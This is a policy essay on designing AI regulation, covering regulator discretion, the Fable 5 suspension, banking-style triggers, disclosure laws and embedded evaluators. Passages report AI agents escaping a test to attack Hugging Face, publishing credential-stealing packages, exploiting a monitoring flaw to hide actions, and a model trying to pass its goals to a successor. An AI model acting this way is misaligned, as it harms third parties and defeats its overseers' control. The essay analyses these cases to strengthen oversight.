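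If-then commitments need only a test that can show whether a model has one particular capability, not a measure of how dangerous it is overall. For weapons, trials with novices come close enough to such a test, provided the law sets the tripwire low enough to allow for errors. If-then commitments are therefore the best form of rule for most of the dangers that developers can already test for.

A formula needs more reliable measurements, because it responds to the size of a change as well as to its existence. The error should be small compared with the changes that ought to alter the requirement, and regulators should have checked early figures against revised ones for a few years. Epoch AI's index may be accurate enough over twelve months, but not over four. For now, a law could use a few broad steps, such as shares of 70%, 80% and 90%, and move companies to a higher step only when growth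 clearly passes a published figure. Noise would then change the share less often, but the steps would bring back some of the sudden jumps that a formula avoids.

A ceiling on risk is the most demanding kind of limit to use. Before adopting one, a government could ask several teams to assess the same companies, with no consequences attached to the results, and see how much their estimates differ. Even if the estimates differed widely, a law could require a developer to answer a specific objection from the assessors, such as that it hasn't tested one way a model could escape monitoring.

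## Limiting the judgement that remains

When an assessor raises an objection and the developer answers it, someone has to decide whether the answer is good enough. Fixed rules also require such decisions. A law may set its tripwire at 20% of novices succeeding in a simulated attack, but an official may still have to rule on whether a trial counts if four of the novices dropped out. A drafter can't remove these judgements, but can specify who makes them, what evidence they need and how long each decision stands.

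### Leniency and punishment

Officials can misuse their judgement by being too lenient. The regulator in the earlier example of the unsafe model gave way because a foreign rival was close, and companies can add to this pressure. AI Futures Project expects companies to try to convince risk assessors that their AI isn't risky, and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist. It also warns that a poorly run system of assessments could crowd out methods that are harder to game. The major companies already test their models before release, so thezvi asks what would happen under mandatory testing to a company whose results were bad.

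Officials can also use their power to punish a company they dislike. AI Futures Project considers limits on compute much safer in this respect. If every frontier company must reserve 70% of its computing power for outside customers, the government cannot raise the figure for only one company. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but an investigator could prove the violation by comparing the company's records with the legal minimum. A risk assessment depends on the assessor's opinion, and nobody can prove that the opinion was biased.

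This argument is right about enforcement, but a uniform limit can still hurt one company more than another. Suppose company A already uses 75% of its chips for customers and company B uses only 30%. A minimum of 70% would not require A to change anything, while B would have to cut the share it uses for everything else from 70% to 30%. An official who wanted to damage B could choose the figure for that reason, but she would have to publish the rule, and it would also bind any company she favoured that was in B's position.

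The main argument for keeping some judgement is that a uniform limit cannot respond to a specific finding, as in the earlier example of a model caught trying to pass its goals on to its successor. AI Futures Project would want the company to withdraw that model, but a compute limit would let the company keep using it. No legislature could list every finding of this kind in advance.

A law can use both methods by setting uniform limits for the industry and giving officials a narrow power over individual models. An official who abused that power could delay a model, which may be very costly for its developer, but could not decide how much research each company does.

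### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took a model off the market without a settled procedure. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a public model built on Mythos 5, its more powerful cybersecurity model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an order at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

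Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter. Other departments did not formally review the decision, according to S&P Global (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the law required no such review.

The department relied on export control law. Lawfare explains that the bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the usual process of publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But using export control law to decide who may use an AI model was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

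The legal basis was also a poor fit. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog identifies two provisions the department cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country, and the department did not explain which such uses the models made possible. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits better but is broad enough to cover almost any frontier model.

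The government did not publish its reasons at the time. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable, and Axios' sources say Amazon had told the government about it. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. It reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak identified a few minor, known software flaws, and it found that other companies' models could discover them too.

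Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* gives a reason to take it more seriously: a jailbreak of Fable could give users access to the cyber abilities of the underlying Mythos model. Outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the order, because the government did not publish a finding they could check.

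Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had spent much of the month meeting officials in Washington. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. These commitments are so general that a rival could learn little from them about how to avoid a similar order.

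Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", which Lawfare calls legally dubious. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a wider suspicion that senior officials choose favourites for personal and political reasons. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. The known facts fit either a grudge or a hurried reaction to what officials thought was a real danger. A biased decision can look the same from outside as an honest one, which is the difficulty AI Futures Project describes.

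OpenAI's case was even less formal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the delay to GPT-5.6 as a response to a reported White House request. Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for federal oversight of frontier models. A company may find a request harder to challenge than an order, because there is no legal decision to appeal and no date on which the request must end. Cato complains that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

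Critics with very different views of AI regulation objected to this way of deciding. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government had in effect created a licensing system without formal tests or agreed thresholds, though it also says truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. The Cato Institute is much more suspicious of licensing, but it also wants Congress to pass a framework that would restrain officials.

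### Amodei's power to block models

Two days before the June order, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, concludes that Anthropic directly asked for what happened. Anthropic did ask for officials to have this kind of power, but not for them to use it in this way. The passage that Gyges quotes makes the power depend on third-party assessment, limits it to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the others worse), and includes a call for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The order concerned one of these risks, but the government announced no independent assessment, and the company had no clear protection against an arbitrary decision.

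The passage from June concerns deployment, but Amodei's proposal had become broader by November. As Mynavi News summarises it, the later version would also let the authorities stop training or internal use if a model poses a risk that society cannot accept, provided they follow clear procedures. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, quotes his separate proposal to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

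A drafter should treat these two grounds differently. The first is a standard, because an official has to decide what society can accept. It is useful for dangers that nobody foresaw, but an official could use it against almost any model. The second can become a contingent rule if the law specifies the thresholds and the safeguards required at each one. A law could therefore allow only short, renewable blocks on the first ground and longer ones on the second.

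There is good reason to cover training and internal use, since some of the worst harms could start inside a company. But hardly anyone outside the company would notice if officials stopped a training run, while the removal of a public model is obvious to millions of people. The government could therefore pressure a company privately, or the company could privately get a block lifted. When officials block training or internal use, the law should at least require them to announce that the order exists and name the rule behind it.

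According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model because aircraft must pass technical inspections before they can fly commercially. The comparison supports checking models before release, but aviation inspectors apply detailed published standards that engineers have developed over decades. Without such standards, an AI agency with the same authority would have much more discretion than an aviation inspector.

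### The regulator as a single point of failure

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the whole plan. He thinks the regulator would be its single point of failure. He complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the large companies to use their lawyers to write the rules and keep competitors out.

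Le Pogam is unfair to Amodei on the first point, since in June Amodei did ask for protection against arbitrary decisions, though such protection is much harder to design than to ask for. The second point is a danger even if the law exempts small companies. An agency with few experts of its own may adopt the tests that today's leaders already use. Those leaders will find the tests easy to pass, while a new company with a different kind of model may have to start from scratch.

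Officials can already remove a model under a law meant for something else, as the June order shows, so refusing to create a blocking power would not solve the problem. A new statute would not solve it either if the old route remained open, because an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could send another export control letter. The statute should therefore make its procedure the only way to block a model on safety grounds, and leave export controls to deal with actual transfers to particular countries.

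Passing such a law could take too long. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's proposals estimates four to six years from the start of the legislative process to an enforceable rule. Congress has to pass the law and fund and staff an agency, and the agency then routinely needs 12 to 24 months to write a rule. Another reader replies that Congress passed emergency laws within days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. A statute passed that quickly would probably contain few protections. Drafters can prepare by writing a short emergency procedure now and putting it in the statute itself, so that it does not have to wait for the agency's detailed rules.

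Requiring two bodies to agree would make the system less dependent on one regulator, but it also has a cost. Suppose each body wrongly votes to block 10% of safe models and wrongly votes to clear 10% of dangerous ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The invented figures give these results:

| Who can block a model | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 10% | 10% |
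| Both bodies must agree | 1% | 19% |
| Either body can act | 19% | 1% |

Each of the last two arrangements reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. A law can do better by using them in sequence. One official could stop a model immediately for a few days, and a second body would have to agree to any extension. A wrongful block would then usually be short. The second body could still clear a dangerous model by mistake, but it would have more evidence than the first official had. The calculation assumes that the bodies err independently, which would be untrue if both relied on the same report from the developer.

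Other laws can limit the damage from a lenient regulator. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter requirements in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed the AI rules, as thezvi and Mynavi News report. A company that the regulator treats unfairly needs a right of appeal, because these measures don't protect it.

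### Forcing the regulator to act

Bank regulators have dealt with pressure to be lenient for much longer. During the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or the government's deposit insurance fund do.

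The table gives a simplified version of the stages and their original thresholds. Banks have to meet other capital ratios as well.

| Stage | Capital | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalised | Total capital below 8% of risk-weighted assets | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, generally within 45 days, and the regulator restricts its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Total capital below 6% of risk-weighted assets | The regulator takes at least one of several listed measures, such as making the bank sell shares or replace managers |
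| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets | The regulator puts the bank into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless it documents why another course is better |

Prompt corrective action restricts the regulator as well as the bank. At the second stage, the regulator can choose between measures but cannot do nothing, which is a version of discretion under a cap. At the third stage, she can still keep the bank open, but only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which has to cover the losses, agrees. Her decision expires after 90 days unless she makes a new one. The law also requires an inspector general to investigate when a failure costs the insurance fund a large amount.

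In June 2011, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, published *Bank Regulation*, a report on how the system had performed in the financial crisis. The report found that regulators had used prompt corrective action ten times as much since 2008, but that this had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process because of falling capital and then failed cost the fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from banks that failed without going through the process.

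The main reason was that the triggers took effect too late. Problems with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appear before its capital falls, so the bank may be beyond saving by the time its capital crosses the threshold. The GAO tested other indicators, including earnings and liquidity, and found they helped predict failure. Regulators had often noticed trouble well before a bank failed and had the discretion to act sooner, but they did not do so consistently.

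These findings suggest that discretion to act early is not enough when officials are reluctant to use it. The GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would require early and forceful action. Prompt corrective action may still have helped. Regulators told the GAO that it encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly, and a comparison of failed banks leaves out those that recovered.

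Several AI triggers could share bank capital's weakness of signalling danger late. A capability test on a finished model may confirm the danger only after staff have used the model for months, and a serious incident comes even later. A law could therefore require a mild first response to an early warning, such as a partial success in a weapons trial or an attempt by the model to disable its monitoring. The regulator would have to order more tests, restrict internal use or require better security within, for example, ten days. She could choose the measure but could not wait for the next warning.

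An AI regulator would also need the access that bank examiners have. A reader of AI Futures Project points out that examiners have a legal right to enter a bank without notice, whereas outside evaluators of AI systems rely on voluntary access that the company can withdraw. An obligation to act on early warnings achieves little if the company can stop the regulator from seeing them.

### A formula that officials may depart from

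Another banking rule lets officials disagree with a formula as long as they do so openly. Banks tend to lend too much in good years and too little after a crash. To moderate this, the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, agreed in 2010 on a countercyclical buffer. The buffer is extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom and can use when the boom ends.

The formula starts with the ratio of a country's total private credit to its economic output. The gap is the number of percentage points by which this ratio is above its long-term trend. The suggested buffer is zero for gaps up to 2 points and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets for gaps of 10 points or more. Between those figures it is

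buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points therefore suggests a buffer of 1.25%. National authorities must calculate and publish this figure, but they do not have to follow it. They are expected to consider other evidence and explain how they reached their decision.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee used this freedom in November 2017. The formula gave a buffer of zero, because British credit was still far below a trend that the boom before 2008 had pushed up. The committee thought this was misleading and set the buffer at 1%, effective a year later. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, it cut the buffer to zero immediately so that banks could keep lending. If it had followed the formula mechanically, it would have had no buffer to cut.

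An AI regulator could do the same with the illustrative formula for computing power in the previous section. If the capability index rose by 16 points in a year, the formula would require companies to use 82% of their computing power for outside customers. An official who thought the index exaggerated progress could set 76%, but would have to explain the 6-percentage-point difference. After several decisions, anyone could check whether the official always departed from the formula in the direction companies wanted.

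This works better for an industry-wide requirement than for a decision about one model, where there may be no formula to compare with the decision. Officials can also write respectable reasons that are not their real ones. But a court or a journalist can test a written reason, for example by asking why the official did not apply it to another company's model.

The notice periods would need to change for AI. Under the Basel rules, authorities announce an increase in the buffer up to twelve months ahead but can reduce it at once, because the emergency they are preparing for is a shortage of lending. In an AI emergency, the government would need to tighten the rule immediately. Loosening it is usually less urgent, so the law could require a month's notice, during which assessors and rival companies could object.

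### A checklist for the drafter

A law that lets officials block a model should include at least the following protections. The time periods are suggestions, but the law should set one in each case.

- Published criteria. The statute lists the risks that can justify a block, and the agency publishes in advance which test results count. The official should also have to check whether comparable models fail the same test. Anthropic claimed that other models on the market could do what Fable did after the jailbreak, and under this requirement the government would have had to answer the claim.
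- Written reasons. The company receives the legal basis, the criterion and the evidence together with the order. If publishing the evidence would help attackers, the official can leave it out of the public version, but whoever hears the appeal must see all of it.
- Deadlines. The official decides within 30 days of receiving complete test results. In an emergency she can act within hours, but she has to provide the full written case within three days. The company also needs a workable deadline. With 90 minutes to comply, Anthropic had little chance to find a way of keeping the models available to Americans.
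- A default if the official is silent. If silence always means approval, an overworked or timid agency will let dangerous models through. If it always means refusal, officials can avoid blame by never deciding. It is better to let the default follow the test results. A model that passes the published tests can go ahead once the deadline expires, while one that fails stays blocked, and its developer can ask a court to order a decision.
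- Appeal. A body that had no part in the decision rules within ten days, with technical experts of its own. The model should stay blocked in the meantime if the alleged harm would be irreversible. The short deadline matters because a company that loses customers every day may otherwise accept whatever conditions the official offers.
- Expiry. An emergency order ends after 14 days unless a second body agrees to extend it, and any other block ends after 90 days unless the official makes a new decision on current evidence. If the 14-day limit had applied to Fable 5, the government would have had to persuade a second body by 26 June or let the model return.

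## Deciding what must be made public

The checklist requires the regulator to publish its criteria and give written reasons for its orders. Lawmakers also have to specify what developers must tell the regulator and what they must tell the public. People call all three kinds of disclosure transparency, but they have different uses and drawbacks.

| Who informs whom | What it makes possible | What it can cost |
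|---|---|---|
| The regulator publishes its criteria and reasons | Developers can plan, and outsiders can see whether officials treat companies alike | Developers learn which tests to aim at, and some evidence may help attackers |
| The developer reports to the regulator | Officials can act on incidents and unreleased models | Secrets can leak from the agency, and a company may look less hard for problems it would have to report |
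| The developer informs the public | Researchers, customers and journalists can check both the company and the regulator | Rivals can copy trade secrets, and companies may publish only bland statements |

To judge whether a company's plan for protecting its model weights is good enough, for example, the regulator needs the details. Customers need to know only that someone competent has checked the plan, and publishing it in full could help someone steal the weights. So the company should give the plan to the regulator, and the result of the inspection should be made public.

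Companies object to public disclosure mainly because of trade secrets. When California required developers of generative AI to reveal what data they train on, Elon Musk's company xAI sued and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A rival could save time by copying a good list of data sources. But the fact that a company keeps something secret is weak evidence that publishing it would do harm. OpenAI, for example, chose to publish pretraining loss figures it had previously kept secret.

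If only the regulator sees a report, trade secrets are safer, but nobody outside can tell whether the regulator acted on it. The law could require the regulator to publish the date and subject of each report and what it did in response.

### What the laws require

The laws rely mainly on two kinds of disclosure. Developers write safety frameworks that set out how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they file incident reports to tell the authorities that something has gone wrong.

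| Law | Safety framework | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published; after a material change, again within 30 days with a justification | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Published | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
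| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Sent to the AI Office, with each update following within five business days | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Unlike the American fines, the European fine grows with the company's revenue. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, while the Californian maximum for one violation is $1 million, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The size of the fine matters because, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains, it may be rational for a developer to break a disclosure law and pay the penalty if honest disclosure would expose it to larger claims under copyright or privacy law.

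California and New York also require large developers to send regular confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) concedes that a developer could understate these risks if no outsider can check, but considers the incentive to mislead weak because the published framework is a written record that others can later use against the company. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal think tank LawAI, trusts developers less in its recommendations for California. The state's summaries have to cover only the assessments that the developer chose to make, so a company can limit what officials learn by investigating less. A written record deters false statements but does little to make a company investigate more.

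Illinois will use auditors for this. From 2028, SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. An auditor can ask the missing questions. But a yearly audit may come long after the company has trained a model and started using it internally.

### What counts as an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the text of the AI Act clearly required it to.

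The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property plausibly fits the attack, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither text is binding. The Act may also be limited to models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible was internal. LawAI argues that the duty applied anyway because a second model, which OpenAI released publicly that month, was also involved.

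A narrower reading has practical consequences. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office, and LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

California's definition is narrower still. Developers must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control of the model, only if it causes death or injury. A third category covers incidents that cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model and no one was hurt, the developer would therefore not have to tell California.

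LawAI would replace these conditions with observable events, such as unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, or a model carrying out a cyberattack by itself. The developer would have to report these events even if no one was hurt. It would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that it could not avoid reporting them by failing to look. This is a better rule than the present one because the developer would report what happened instead of having to estimate how much catastrophic risk has increased.

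It would also produce many more reports. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. An agency with a small staff could miss the important reports. Requiring a short notice first, and a full report only if the agency asks for one, would keep the work manageable. SB 53 does not currently let the agency demand a follow-up.

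Other developers also need to know about incidents, because their systems may have the same weakness. SB 53 does not let the state pass reports on to them, and the public gets only aggregated information once a year. LawAI suggests confidential alerts to the companies at risk. It also suggests that the EU could be more lenient with companies that report all their incidents, a weaker version of the protection that aviation gives to people who report mistakes. A drafter would have to limit such protection to the act of reporting, or a company could escape liability for a reckless test by reporting it promptly.

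California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older and more general grounds than SB 53. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, that would be about $200,000 per defendant, so the state's requests for a court order and the surrender of profits matter far more. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the suit.

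### How well disclosure works

Companies were becoming less open before these laws took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

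Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which had new indicators and included several companies for the first time. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing the computing power and energy figures it had given a year earlier. The large American developers scored near the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. Market pressure may therefore produce only limited disclosure, which supports making disclosure compulsory.

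The index also suggests which disclosures to make compulsory. Companies usually publish the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities, but say too little about the methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

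The results came out in December 2025, a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot show what the law has achieved. There seems to be no full study of compliance with SB 53 yet. The closest is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which examines how companies change their safety frameworks and whether they admit it.

Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers. In the eight pairs where the company had published some account of the revision, Zhu found 392 changes to the company's commitments. The accounts clearly identified 36% of these changes, mentioned only the general kind of change for another 34%, and omitted the remaining 30%.

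Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies' accounts of their changes failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the figure and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

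Companies failed to identify 60% of changes before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards. There were so few revisions that the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the law has helped. Zhu thinks the law has the wrong requirement. SB 53 requires a developer to justify changing its framework, which it can do without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up comparison of the two texts would take almost no effort to produce and would meet much of this requirement.

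These percentages are less exact than they look. Zhu wrote the coding rules alone, and Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, although Anthropic's own frameworks were among the documents. The coders often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The finding that matters most to someone drafting rules, that weakenings get less publicity, held up in these checks.

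Published frameworks at least give outsiders commitments to hold a company to. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that the company denied this. Without a published framework, the group would have had much less basis for its accusation.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

The record of changes to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and Responsible Scaling Policy supports part of thezvi's charge that the company writes one document for the law and another "for real".

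Anthropic issued the compliance framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, and has revised it three times. According to the list of changes that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic changed the framework's threshold for automated AI research in July 2026 to match version 3.4 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Changing the legal document to match the voluntary one is hard to reconcile with the idea that the voluntary policy was written only for show, at least on that danger. The compliance framework also covers harmful manipulation, one of the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice, so Anthropic had an ordinary reason to write a separate document for regulators.

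Other evidence is less favourable. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it moved its commitments on security audits to a compliance document but did not say so in its account of the revision. It has also removed the three earlier versions of the compliance framework from the site that hosted them, so nobody can check its list of changes against the texts. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most revisions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it did not publish one for the February revision, which was the largest.

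The charge also assumes that the voluntary document is the one Anthropic follows in practice. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. California can fine Anthropic for breaking that framework, but Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy whenever it likes. Any company therefore has a reason to promise less in the legal document. To prove thezvi's charge, someone would have to find a model that the two documents treat differently and show that Anthropic followed the voluntary one. A law could make this much easier by requiring developers to list every difference between their legal framework and any other safety policy they apply to the same models.

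### Embedded evaluators

Documents contain only what a company has chosen to write down. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

OpenAI had already tried something similar. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators have not verified this. The pilot shows that outsiders can find such flaws in three weeks. But OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary,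 and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from that summary.

The companies' later arrangements differ considerably:

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can request narrow redactions, which METR may describe and dispute |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; staff whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI can withhold information on security or trade-secret grounds |
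| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has come closer to its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October the company gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. But METR is the only evaluator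 with this status. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was also awkward. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic started with the consulting firm Accenture, that it pays Accenture for the work, and that the two already run a joint business group. An evaluator that could lose a large contract has an obvious reason to soften its criticism. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

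OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November, and they fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to staff matters because evaluators learn what they have missed. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would probably deter anyone who wants to report a problem quietly.

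Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what evidence appears there, although Apollo may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which may be the most important omission, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

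OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also gives the assessors access to unreleased models and some training data, which few outsiders have ever had. Companies have reason to be cautious, since an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival. To address that risk, the summer pilot had the researchers use OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Such precautions protect secrets while still allowing evaluators to speak to the people who know most.

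A law could start from METR's ideal, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), of access comparable to what "an employee studying similar questions" would have. Companies will argue about what that standard includes, so the statute should also give evaluators a few fixed rights: to interview any employee in private, to read internal messages about safety, to check whether the company keeps its commitments, and to publish a list of what they could not examine. If the regulator chose the evaluator and paid it from a levy on the industry, the company could not replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

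### Publishing research so that nobody has to classify it

Disclosure can sometimes replace an official's judgement. Under AI Futures Project's minimum compute shares for safety research, an auditor needs to check only that a company published the research, which is far easier than deciding what the research was for. A company that used this compute to make its models stronger would have to publish its discoveries, and its rivals could use them.

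This deterrent works best on a company in the lead. A company that is behind loses less by sharing a discovery, and may be glad to use the reserved computing power on stronger models even if everyone sees the results. Companies abroad that the law does not cover would see them too, so a major discovery could speed up the work that the government is trying to slow. The rule also can't ensure that the safety research is useful, because a company could satisfy it with experiments that help nobody.

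The exceptions still require some judgement. When researchers ask to withhold details, AI Futures Project would instruct the auditors to make sure that the company still publishes any progress in capabilities. An auditor would then have to recognise such progress, which is the judgement the rule was meant to avoid. But she would have to make it only for the disputed parts, and she would have access to the full records.

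The group considers another version competitive with this one, in which the research would stay inside the company while auditors confirmed that it was about safety and estimated how much it could improve the company's best models. This would protect secrets better but would need far more expert auditors. A company could also meet its quota by donating computing power to outside safety nonprofits. Then nobody would need to examine the company's motives, but the nonprofits might not have access to the newest models, where the research is most urgent.

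### Public criteria and private questions

Tests are the most damaging thing to publish, because developers can train models on the tasks until the score measures little beyond performance on those tasks. But if a test is wholly secret, developers don't know what the law requires, and an official could change the test to suit a favoured company.

Schools handle this problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret. An AI regulator could publish which ability it tests, the scoring method, the pass mark and some sample tasks, but draw the test tasks from a private collection. For this reason, AI Futures Project recommends including some private benchmarks in any measure of capability.

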